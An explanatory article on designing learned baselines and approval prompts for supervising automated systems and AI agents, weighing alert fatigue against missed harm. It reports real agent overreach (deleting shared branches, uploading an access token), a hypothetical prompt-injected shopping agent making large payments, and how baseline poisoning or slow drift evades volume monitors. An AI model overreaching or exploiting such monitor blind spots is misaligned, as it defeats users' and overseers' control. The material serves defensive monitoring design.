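# Adaptive Baselines and Alert Fatigue in Human-Supervised Automated Systems

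## Supervision, learned baselines and alert fatigue: the basic ideas

Many automated systems carry out most actions by themselves and refer a few to a human supervisor. For example, prescribing software warns a doctor about a drug order, a security system flags an unusual login, and an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system) asks its user before deleting something. Designers have to decide which events deserve a person's attention. People who get too many alerts tend to stop looking at them closely, a problem known as alert fatigue.

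Suppose an assistant works for one office worker, and on an ordinary day it sends about twenty messages and edits a few dozen files. One afternoon the worker asks it to tidy a shared folder, and the assistant prepares to delete four hundred files, some of which belong to colleagues. The request arguably covers these deletions, but the worker may have meant only a few old drafts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the permission system in the company's coding agent, lists several real mistakes of this kind from an internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a software project) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for is called overreach.

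### Terms

Escalation means passing an action to a person for a decision instead of letting it proceed. An AI agent usually escalates through an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action before it happens. The agent could escalate every action, or it could follow standing rules, which settle a whole class of actions in advance ("never delete", "always ask before sending"). It could also compare each action with a baseline, a statistical description of what is normal for one user, patient, device or agent. Four hundred deletions in a day would stand out against a baseline of ten. An adaptive baseline keeps updating from new behaviour, so a worker who moves to a busier job soon stops getting prompts about the extra messages.

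Any such filter makes two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Lowering one usually raises the other, since a stricter filter catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones. The likelihood that a given alert is real depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful.

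A baseline also picks out unusual activity rather than harmful activity, and much unusual activity has a good reason behind it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the rules that security teams use to detect attacks, cites measurements from a security operations centre, the office where analysts watch an organisation's networks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, while 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a legitimate business explanation.

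### The base-rate calculation

Suppose the office assistant takes 2,000 actions and one of them is harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 5% of harmless ones. On average it catches 0.9 harmful actions, and it flags 5% of the other 1,999, which is about 100. The share of alerts that are real is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 100), or just under 1%. In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false positive rate *f*:

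share of alerts that are real = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When *b* is very small, the false positive term dominates. A detector that missed no harm would raise the share of real alerts in this example only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.4% would leave about eight false alerts, and roughly one alert in ten would be real.

A false positive rate of 0.4% is attainable, but with a trade-off. Anthropic measured this rate for an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver. A fast filter checks each risky action and leans towards blocking, then a slower model re-checks whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic estimated the false positive rate from 10,000 real actions in its own staff's sessions, and the miss rate from 52 real cases of overreach. The table applies those rates to the 2,000 actions above.

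| Detector | False positive rate | Miss rate | False alerts | Harmful actions caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 10% | 100 | 0.90 | 0.9% |
| Worked example, fewer false positives | 0.4% | 10% | 8 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Anthropic, fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 170 | 0.93 | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 8 | 0.83 | 9% |

The second stage removes about 160 needless interruptions but lets through more of the harm. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases.

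The argument is an old one in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a hundred false alarms a day, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that staff would already have stopped caring about them. This was a guess based on research on power stations, paper mills and ships, as Axelsson found no experiments with security staff.

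An alert budget is the number of alerts that the available people can examine properly in a given time. If the office worker will read ten prompts with care while the assistant takes its 2,000 actions, the false positive rate has to stay below about half a per cent. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) presents a method that takes the number of alerts operators can consider and calculates how extreme an event must be to trigger one. With a budget of one alert a minute and nearly 2,500 detectors monitoring a network, a fixed threshold produced 0.64 alerts a minute. The budget controls only the volume of alerts, so attacks that look less strange than the day's oddest harmless events will still fall below the threshold.

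### Four things people call alert fatigue

Researchers do not agree on what alert fatigue is. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many defined it only loosely or not at all. Their proposed working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitisation. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* used the term just as broadly. Some described clicking alerts away automatically, while others meant the effort of reading and interpreting them. The term covers at least four separate mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

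Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain it as the brain comparing each new warning with a mental model of earlier ones and giving less attention to those that match. If that is right, response should fall with each exposure, recover partly after a rest, and fall more slowly when the warning's appearance keeps changing. Their three-week field experiment fits this account. Participants were told to refuse apps that asked for risky permissions, and their refusal rate fell from 87% to 64%, with a slower decline among those who saw varied warnings.

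Overload is a shortage of time or mental capacity, caused here by having too much to sort through at once. If it explains alert fatigue, a new alert that arrives among many others should fare as badly as an old one. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested this explanation against desensitisation, their word for habituation, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over time. Both findings favour overload. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient, but this is harder to interpret because a doctor who had a good reason to dismiss a reminder once may well have the same reason when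 it reappears.

The cry-wolf effect is distrust of an alarm that has often been wrong. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, summarise earlier experiments in which false alarms lowered trust, slowed people's reactions and made them less likely to respond. If distrust is the cause, how readily people respond should depend on the share of alerts that prove real, regardless of how many there are, and a night's rest should not improve it. Some of this distrust is justified. If 0.9% of alerts are real, checking every one is worthwhile only when the harm at stake is more than about 110 times as great as the burden of a check. The harm from a deleted archive is probably that large, but the harm from a clumsy email is not.

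False alarms do not automatically lead to distrust. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Of these, 47% were false, yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late. The controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they evidently had other information to go on, whereas the user of an AI agent may have only the prompt.

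The last mechanism is the tendency to miss rare targets, which psychologists study with search tasks such as finding a weapon in X-ray images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original result from Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people see rare targets about as well as common ones but demand more evidence before reporting them. This shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. If this explanation is correct, a fresh, unhurried reviewer with few prompts to read will still miss harmful ones if they are rare.

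Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention instead. The disagreement matters for design because a reviewer whose threshold for flagging a problem is too high needs a reason to lower it, while one whose mind has wandered needs shorter spells of watching. Both accounts come from visual search, so applying them to written approval prompts is an extrapolation.

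All four mechanisms can act on the same person. At a 5% false positive rate, the office worker sees about a hundred prompts, many of them alike, and at most one matters. Reducing the rate to 0.4% should help with all four mechanisms, because the worker has fewer prompts to get used to or sort through, and a larger share of them deserve attention. For the same reason, an improvement after this change would not show which mechanism was responsible. Changing the prompts' appearance is easier and is a better test of the cause, since it mainly addresses habituation.

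### Why a high approval rate does not prove fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. It suggests that many are clicking by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, the high approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking. Suppose the office assistant asks about all 2,000 actions. A flawless reviewer approves 1,999 of them, or 99.95%, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. These rates are too close to tell the two reviewers apart. Hospital override rates, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, have the same weakness. Ancker and colleagues cite a range of 49% to 96% and note that many overrides are appropriate.

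Careless approval can have causes other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that gave the user too little information to judge by. Even an alert user could approve a prompt to run a setup script because it looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, identifies pressure to deliver work on time as another cause.

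The most informative measure of human review is the share of bad requests that people refuse. A flawless reviewer scores 100%, and one who approves everything without reading scores zero. Someone who rejects everything would also score 100%, so the share of good requests refused is needed too. Measuring refusals of bad requests requires knowing which requests were bad, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic reviewer at the time, but this figure, unlike the 97%, is evidence of how closely people pay attention.

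### The dilemma

If a system asks its supervisor about everything, the supervisor stops paying enough attention for the questions to be useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to supervise it while trying to do their own work, and describes users who approve prompt after prompt just to keep it running. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce it deliberately.

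Learning what is normal reduces the number of prompts, but the system may come to treat harm as normal. Axelsson listed as a drawback of self-learning detectors that an attacker could teach them to accept illegitimate activity. Harm can also come to be accepted without an attacker. Security teams often silence a false alarm by writing an exception into the detection rule, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. A baseline of quantities also misses harm that leaves the quantities unchanged, as when the office assistant sends its usual twenty messages and one of them carries a confidential file to the wrong person.

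The two problems also make each other worse. A system that learns from a user's approvals treats each one as evidence of what the user wants, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If a tired user approves forty deletions without reading them, the assistant learns that such deletions are acceptable and may carry out the next forty without prompting the user.

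### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory, such as the base-rate calculation, shows what must follow from given error rates, but it cannot predict how a person will react to the hundredth prompt. Tests on recorded data can measure those error rates and count the prompts a baseline would have produced, but they cannot show how people would have answered those prompts, because no one saw them.

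Controlled experiments can isolate causes, because the researcher decides who sees what and knows which requests are bad. But they are less realistic. Anthropic's testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, and they were not working on their own code. Field records capture people doing their real jobs, but usually without an independent check on which alerts deserved a response, and several causes tend to change at once. Such records are also scarce in some fields. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) graded 87 core studies by the setting of their evidence and found that only a small subset came from working operations.

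Trials of remedies come closest to the practical question, but a trial that counts only prompts can make a remedy look more successful than it is. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote their own standing rules for an agent. These users saw fewer prompts about overreach than people using the other designs, but they approved more of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 themselves.

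## How a system learns a user's normal volume of actions

Dorothy Denning's 1987 model of intrusion detection keeps a learned baseline, or profile, for each user. It compares every new log entry with that user's profile, updates the profile and reports anomalies. A separate set of rules covers known kinds of misuse. Many later intrusion detectors follow this design.

*The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) fully describes the statistics used by NIDES, a system from the research institute SRI International. NIDES learns what is normal for each user and flags large departures from it. It stores only summary figures, such as averages and frequencies, so it does not need to keep the whole log.

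The designer of such a system has to choose what to count, collect some history, fit a distribution to it, set a threshold, decide what happens when a count crosses it, and keep the baseline up to date.

### Choosing what to count

A count combines a type of action, a target and a time window, as in "files deleted from shared folders per hour". The useful counts depend on the agent's job. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, suggests counting outgoing emails for a customer-support agent, and code commits and executed commands for a coding agent.

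Narrow counts are more sensitive than broad ones. If the office assistant usually deletes two files a day from shared folders, thirty such deletions in one day would stand out, but they would barely change a total of 2,000 actions of all kinds. But a narrow count that is nearly always zero gives little basis for judging what is usual, and each extra count adds another chance of a false alarm.

Because NIDES has little data on each of a user's least-used files, it combines them into one "rare" category that makes up about 1% of past activity. An intruder browsing the account might open each of these files only once or twice, which is weak evidence, but together they could make up 30% of recent activity. Grouping the files makes heavy use of a single rare file harder to notice. A "new" category counts things the user has not touched recently. If new commands normally make up 0.1% of log entries,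 four among the last 200 entries stand out because only 0.2 would be expected.

The time window determines which surges are visible. NIDES measures volume with a count that fades over time. When a new action arrives, *t* minutes after the last one, the count becomes

*Q*_new = 1 + 2^(−*t*/*h*) · *Q*_old

where *h* is the half-life, the time in which an action loses half its weight. NIDES runs three of these counts side by side, with half-lives of 1, 10 and 60 minutes. Suppose the office assistant spreads 20 messages evenly over an eight-hour day, one every 24 minutes. The 60-minute count then settles near 4. If the assistant sends all 20 in one burst, the count reaches about 20, although the daily total is the same.

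The baseline also depends on whose actions are counted. AWS recommends a baseline for each agent, but one agent may serve many people. Suppose it serves 100 users who each send about 20 messages a day, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the day-to-day variation) of 10. If the users vary independently, the agent's total averages 2,000 messages a day with a standard deviation of 100. An extra 200 messages from one user's account would be two standard deviations above average for the agent, but twenty for that user.

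### Warm-up and updating

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data to establish each agent's baseline. Until then, the counts don't reliably show what volume is normal, so the system has to use preset rules to determine which actions need approval. Any undesirable behavior the agent repeats during this period also becomes part of the baseline.

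The simplest baseline is an average of the daily counts. To make it adaptive, a system can use an exponentially weighted average:

*m*_new = (1 − λ) · *m*_old + λ · *x*

Here *m* is the average, *x* is the latest day's count, and λ is the weight given to that day. With λ = 0.1, a day of 40 messages raises an average of 20 to 22. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes, expands the formula to show that a day's weight is multiplied by 1 − λ each following day. The system only has to store the current average. It can update the variance, the square of the standard deviation, in the same way, with the squared difference between the latest count and the old average in place of *x*.

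At λ = 0.1, a day loses half its weight in about a week. NIDES uses a 30-day half-life for its long-term profiles, or a λ of about 0.023. According to *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual for the SAS statistics package, an exponentially weighted average has the same long-run control limits as a plain average over the last *w* days when λ = 2/(*w* + 1). By that rule, the 30-day half-life is equivalent to a window of about 87 days.

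A smaller λ makes the baseline steadier but slower to follow a real change. With a daily standard deviation of 10 messages, random variation moves the average by about 2.3 messages at λ = 0.1 and 1.1 at λ = 0.023. If a busier job takes the worker from 20 messages a day to 40, the baseline closes 90% of the gap in 22 days at λ = 0.1 and in about 100 days at λ = 0.023. As good practice, AWS suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for settled agents, but it cites no measurements to support these periods.

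### From a baseline to a threshold

The usual measure of how far a count lies from the baseline is the z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation. If the assistant deletes ten files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 8, then 400 deletions have a z-score of about 49. A common choice is to flag anything above 3.

The result depends heavily on *s*, and a designer who assumes the wrong distribution can get *s* badly wrong. If a user sends 20 messages a day on average, the textbook model for the daily count is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 4.5, so the threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about 33. If the model is right, the user will exceed that threshold on about one ordinary day a year.

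But people do not send messages at a steady rate. They have meetings, deadlines and days off, and one message often leads to several more. If the real standard deviation is 10, about one ordinary day in ten goes over 33, and the three-deviation threshold should be 50. A system that assumed a Poisson distribution would interrupt this user every couple of weeks when nothing unusual had happened.

On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about one day in 740 would cross the line at 50. Daily counts usually cross it more often because they have a longer upper tail: they cannot fall below zero but can rise a long way. The negative binomial distribution, which treats each day as Poisson but lets the underlying rate vary between days, often fits better. With the same mean and standard deviation, it puts about one day in 115 above 50.

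A percentile threshold flags any daily count higher than, say, 99% of past daily counts, so the designer doesn't have to choose a distribution. This method needs a long history, and a four-week warm-up provides only 28 days. If those days are typical and independent of each other, the next ordinary day still has a 1 in 29 chance of exceeding them all. To get fewer false alarms than that, the designer must either wait longer or assume something about the shape of the distribution's tail.

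NIDES uses a variant of the percentile method that scores a count by how rarely past counts fell in the same range. For each range, it adds up the shares of all ranges that are equally rare or rarer, then converts the total into the z-score that a normal variable would exceed, in either direction, with the same probability. The table applies this method to Javitz and Valdes's example of a user whose recent activity, measured in log entries, has fallen into six ranges.

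| Recent log entries | Share of past values | Share in ranges at least as rare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1% | 1% | 2.6 |
| 10–20 | 7% | 8% | 1.8 |
| 20–40 | 35% | 100% | 0 |
| 40–80 | 18% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 80–160 | 28% | 65% | 0.5 |
| 160–320 | 11% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Over 320 | never seen | 0% | 4.0 (the maximum) |

The quietest range of activity scores higher than the busiest range seen before. That makes sense for detecting intruders, since someone else may be using an unusually quiet account. A designer who wants to limit an AI agent's overreach would probably score only unusually high activity, because an assistant that deletes fewer files than usual is not overreaching.

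NIDES then averages the squares of all its scores into a single number for each user. One combined score produces fewer false alarms than dozens of separate tests, but it dilutes a surge in a single count. The average is about 1 on an ordinary day. With forty counts, a maximum score on one raises the average only to about 1.4.

### Weekly rhythms and outliers

An average of 20 messages a day could mean 27 on each weekday and 2 on each day of the weekend. A Sunday with 25 messages would stay below every threshold discussed so far, even though that is more than twelve times the usual Sunday count. An ordinary Monday would already use up much of the margin between the average and those thresholds.

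A system can estimate one factor for each day of the week and one for each hour of the day, then multiply them to get a baseline for any hour of the week. This takes 31 numbers, while a separate baseline for each hour of the week would take 168, each with only four observations after a four-week warm-up. Multiplying the factors fails when the pattern of hours differs between days, for example if the worker sends a weekly report every Friday at five.

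NIDES fades its counts of volume by clock time, because they are meant to detect bursts. For measures such as which files a user opens, it fades old data by the number of log entries instead, so a quiet weekend does not erase the record of recent behaviour.

A single outlier can distort both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the warm-up covers ten days with these message counts: 14, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24, 25 and 220. On the last day the worker sent an invitation to the whole company. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 63, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be about 230, and the company-wide invitation would not have crossed it.

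The median, or middle value, is 20.5. Spread around it can be measured with the median absolute deviation, the middle value of the distances from the median. Here it is 3, and multiplying it by 1.48 gives about 4.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation on a normal curve. A threshold set three of these scaled units above the median is about 34, and the mailing is well above it.

If a user deletes nothing on most days, the median and the median absolute deviation of daily deletions are both zero, so a single deletion counts as infinitely unusual. Rare actions like this need a minimum spread, or a fixed limit instead of a learned one. The median also doesn't reflect legitimate peaks that come only once a month, so an accountant's assistant would set off an alarm at every month-end.

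Outliers can distort the baseline just as much after the warm-up. Suppose the assistant that averages ten deletions a day, with a standard deviation of 8 and a threshold of 34, deletes 400 files one afternoon. If the system adds that day to the baseline with λ = 0.1, the average rises to 49, the standard deviation to 124 and the threshold to about 420. Another 400 deletions the next day would then pass without a prompt. A system can avoid this by leaving a flagged day out of the baseline until someone confirms that it was legitimate, or by capping how much any one day can contribute. It should also compare each count with the old baseline before updating, so that a surge cannot raise the threshold it is compared with. NIDES does this by updating its profiles once a day, usually around midnight. A gradual rise that never crosses the threshold is harder to keep out of the baseline.

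### New users

A new user has no history, so Javitz and Valdes suggest starting NIDES's volume counts at zero or near the average for similar users. The second option gives a sensible baseline on the first day, and the system can then shift towards the user's own data as that data accumulates.

A standard way to do this is to treat the peer group's average as if the system had already observed it for a few days. Statisticians express this as a Gamma prior, a distribution describing what is known about the user's rate before any data arrive. With Poisson counts, updating it only requires adding up actions and days. Suppose colleagues in the same role average 20 messages a day, and the designer gives this figure the weight of two days, or 40 messages. The new user sends 200 messages in the first five days, an average of 40 a day. The estimate is

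(40 + 200) / (2 + 5) ≈ 34

After one day of 40 messages the estimate would have been 27, and after twenty such days it would be 38. The peer group's influence fades as the days accumulate, so nobody has to decide when the warm-up is over.

The weight of two days should depend on how alike the peers are and how much each person's count varies from day to day. The general formula divides the daily variance by the variance between the peers' averages. For Poisson counts with a mean of 20, the daily variance is also 20, so a weight of two days is right if the peers' averages have a variance of 10 (a standard deviation of about 3.2). If the daily standard deviation is instead 10, the daily variance is 100 and the right weight is ten days. Five busy days are then weaker evidence that the new user is usually busy, and the estimate falls from 34 to (200 + 200) / (10 + 5), or about 27.

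The threshold for a new user should also be wider at first, because the average is uncertain. The method's accuracy depends on the choice of peers. Grouping a recruiter with software engineers will cause needless prompts about messages, while the opposite mistake could let an engineer send far too many before anyone noticed.

### Setting the threshold from an alert budget

A threshold of three standard deviations is only a convention. A designer can work backwards from the alert budget instead.

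Suppose a company has 500 users, and its reviewers can examine five alerts a day about message volume. Harmful surges are rare, so nearly all of these alerts will be false alarms. To stay within the reviewers' capacity, each user can trigger an alert on at most 1% of ordinary days. For a user who averages 20 messages a day with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold that meets this limit is about 49 messages under the negative binomial model. If all 500 users were like this one, a threshold of 50 would produce about four false alerts a day, whereas a normal distribution would predict fewer than one.

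Each count's share of the false-alert budget shrinks quickly as the system counts more things. If the system kept ten counts for each user, all varying the way message counts do, the same thresholds would produce about 43 false alerts a day. To bring that back to five, the designer would have to limit each count to a false alert on only 0.1% of days, which raises the message threshold from about 49 to about 64. Every added count makes the system less sensitive on all the others unless the budget grows. The designer can also divide the budget unevenly, for example by giving deletions a larger share than calendar entries.

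Setting each user's limit at the same percentile of their own past activity spreads the false alarms evenly across users. A single limit for everyone, such as 50 messages a day, would send most of the alerts to the busiest people, who would then have the most reason to start ignoring them.

Javitz and Valdes point out that the false positive rate can mean either the share of a normal user's log entries that exceed the threshold or the chance that a normal user triggers an alert at some point during an average day. Only the daily rate, multiplied by the number of users, approximates the workload. At a rate of 0.1% per entry, a user who generates 1,000 log entries a day will exceed the threshold once on an average day. NIDES used the rate per entry at the time, and Javitz and Valdes left the daily rate for later. They imagined a security officer who would ignore the lowest alert levels and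 be notified only of those that correspond to an average of three false alerts a day.

### False alarms against delay

Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but also delays the detection of real changes. Engineers have studied this trade-off in control charts since well before the first intrusion detectors. A control chart tracks a factory process and signals when the process departs from its target. Engineers measure a chart by its average run length, the average number of observations before it signals, which should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has.

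A threshold on each day's count uses only that day's evidence. It detects large surges at once but is slow to detect moderate increases that persist. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, describes the standard alternative, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, which Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of the excess over the baseline:

*C*_new = max(0, *C*_old + *x* − *m* − *k*)

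The allowance *k* pulls the total back towards zero on ordinary days, and the chart signals when the total exceeds a limit *h*. The best *k* is half the increase the designer wants to detect. For a rise from 20 to 30 messages a day, *k* is 5, so each day adds its count minus 25 to the total. If *h* is 44, three consecutive days of 40 messages raise the total from zero to 45 and trigger a signal, although each day's count is below a daily limit of 50.

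The table compares the two methods for this rise, with a standard deviation of 10. The CUSUM figures come from Bourazas's formulas and limits, and the daily threshold figures come from the normal curve.

| Average days between false alarms, per user | Daily threshold | Days to detect the rise with a daily threshold | Days to detect the rise with a CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 7 | 5 |
| 200 | 46 | 17 | 7 |
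| 500 | 49 | 33 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 55 | 10 |

Going from a false alarm every 50 days to one every 1,000 makes the daily threshold about eight times slower to signal an increase, but only doubles the CUSUM's delay. The CUSUM is clearly better for moderate, lasting increases, but the daily threshold is better for a sudden jump to 60 messages, which it signals the same day. The CUSUM with a limit of 44 needs two days. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both. The moving average can also serve as a detector, and according to the Montana State notes, it performs about as well as a CUSUM when the designer sets limits on the average itself. With λ = 0.25, the three-deviation limit for this user's average would be about 31.

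All these figures assume that the designer knows the true spread and that one day's count is unrelated to the next. Bourazas shows how much both assumptions matter. If a CUSUM is designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations but the real standard deviation is twice the assumed one, false alarms come about every 15 observations. The office worker whose counts vary more than a Poisson model allows would see a similar increase. In project work, busy days also tend to follow busy days, and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days shortens the interval between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. The standard remedy is to predict each day's count from the days before it and run the chart on the prediction errors.

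Run lengths are also measured in observations. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so its designer may want to check every minute. At that rate, an average run length of 500 means a false alarm roughly every eight hours, or about one per working day for each user. Checking more often catches a surge sooner, but keeping the same alert budget requires a much stricter threshold at each check.

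### When a count crosses the line

If the system counts deletions only as they happen, a threshold of 50 does not protect the first 50 files. If the agent has to submit its plan first, the system can compare all 400 deletions with the baseline before any file is deleted. An agent cannot always plan ahead, because it often chooses its next action only after seeing the result of the last.

The system should also prompt the user only once each time activity crosses the threshold. Without a rule about repeats, the 51st deletion would trigger a prompt, and so would every deletion after it. NIDES notifies the security officer only when the alert level changes, and it clears the alert once the score has fallen far enough. An AI agent could similarly ask once and let the user approve a specific number, such as "up to 400 files in this folder".

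AWS's guidance for teams that run agents for an organisation varies the response with the type of anomaly. Performance problems go to automated investigation, unusual behaviour goes to a human reviewer, and security-related anomalies trigger immediate escalation. AWS gives alert fatigue as a reason not to treat every anomaly as equally urgent.

For severe anomalies, AWS recommends containment without waiting for a person. The system saves a copy of the agent's memory and pending operations, revokes its credentials, and notifies the processes that depend on it so they can switch to a fallback. People can override this, and AWS suggests requiring more than one person to authorise the agent's return. Automatic containment limits the harm an agent can do while its supervisors are asleep or busy, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one stops an agent that people rely on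 instead of taking someone a moment to read. It therefore needs a stricter threshold than a prompt does.

### A proposed standard for agents

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for recording agents' behaviour and comparing it with baselines. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI published the draft in April 2026 and revised it in August, and the revision expires on 27 February 2027. It is not a standard. The IETF's record of the April version lists it as an individual document with no publication stream, and every Internet-Draft carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress.

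The proposal requires two baselines for each agent and a comparison of new behaviour with both. It recommends windows of 24 hours and 90 days. The shorter baseline reacts quickly, and a large gap between the two is a warning sign. Each baseline records the mean, standard deviation and 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of events per minute. Percentiles are more practical for per-minute counts than for daily counts, because 90 days provide nearly 130,000 per-minute counts but only 90 daily ones. Each baseline also covers the mix of action types, the variety of tools, the cost per task, the concentration of payments among recipients and, where relevant, the usual hours and days of activity.

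Sharif also compares each agent with a peer group. A recognised authority must sign the list of members, since an agent that falsely claimed to belong to a busier group would get a looser baseline. A score between 0 and 1 combines the agent's deviations in rate, action type and tool choice with its deviation from peer behaviour. The draft leaves the weights to whoever builds the system, so two compliant systems could score the same event very differently.

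The draft illustrates the method with an invented shopping agent that handles about eight events a minute and usually pays around $40 at a time. An attacker's hidden instructions make it attempt fifteen payments of $5,000 to an unfamiliar recipient within 30 seconds. The rate is nearly four times the usual one and triggers an alert, but an alert based only on the count would come late. The agent normally handles about four events in 30 seconds, so under a Poisson model the threshold of three standard deviations above the mean is ten. The eleventh payment would be the first to exceed it, after $50,000 had been sent. The new recipient and the rarely used payment method are unusual from the first payment, so they are more useful signals here than the rate. Sharif reports no tests of the method on real agents.

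### What volume cannot show

A confidential file sent to the wrong person hardly changes the day's message count. Even if it raises the count from 20 to 21, the z-score is only 0.1. No choice of λ, distribution or threshold can fix this, because the day's volume is ordinary. More sensitive thresholds would only add false alarms about other days.

Javitz and Valdes designed NIDES with this limit in mind. They describe the statistical part as a last resort for misuse that nobody has thought of yet, and say that any action already known to be serious should be impossible or covered by an explicit rule. In their example, a user who routinely exploits a flaw to gain full control of the system would not look anomalous, because the behaviour is normal for that user. Sharif acknowledges that the framework for AI agents has the same limit and cannot detect harmful behaviour that always stays within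 the baseline.

Rules about severity and reversibility have to fill this gap. Severity is how much harm an action could do if it turned out to be wrong, and reversibility is whether someone could undo it. Moving a file to the recycle bin does little harm and is easy to undo, so a volume limit is probably enough. Permanently deleting a shared archive or transferring money should require approval even the first time. Giving severe actions more weight in the count could still let one through without approval. If a permanent deletion counted as 50 ordinary ones and a prompt appeared only when the daily total exceeded 50, a permanent deletion would trigger a prompt only if there were another deletion that day. Raising the weight until a single permanent deletion always exceeded the threshold would have the same effect as a rule requiring approval every time.

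These rules use up the alert budget much faster than volume limits do. If three of the worker's 20 daily messages go outside the company, a rule that triggers a prompt for every external message produces about 345 prompts in 115 days, while the volume threshold of 50 would produce about one false alarm. A narrower rule that triggers a prompt only the first time the assistant sends an attachment to a given outside address would produce far fewer prompts, but it would miss a confidential file sent to an outsider who had received attachments before.

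## Why learned baselines drift, and how they can be gamed

People's work changes, for example with a new job or a busy season, so a baseline has to adapt. AWS warns that a baseline frozen when an agent goes into service will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

Learned baselines miss some changes that a person should see. An assistant may delete slightly more files each week without any single week looking unusual enough to trigger a prompt. Someone who has gained control of an account may also use baseline poisoning, which means deliberately raising the account's activity so that a later data theft looks ordinary.

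The counts alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, since a rise from 20 messages to 60 looks the same whatever caused it. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes this problem in a detector for traffic on a research network, and notes that a learning detector cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. The six months of real traffic in the study changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker.

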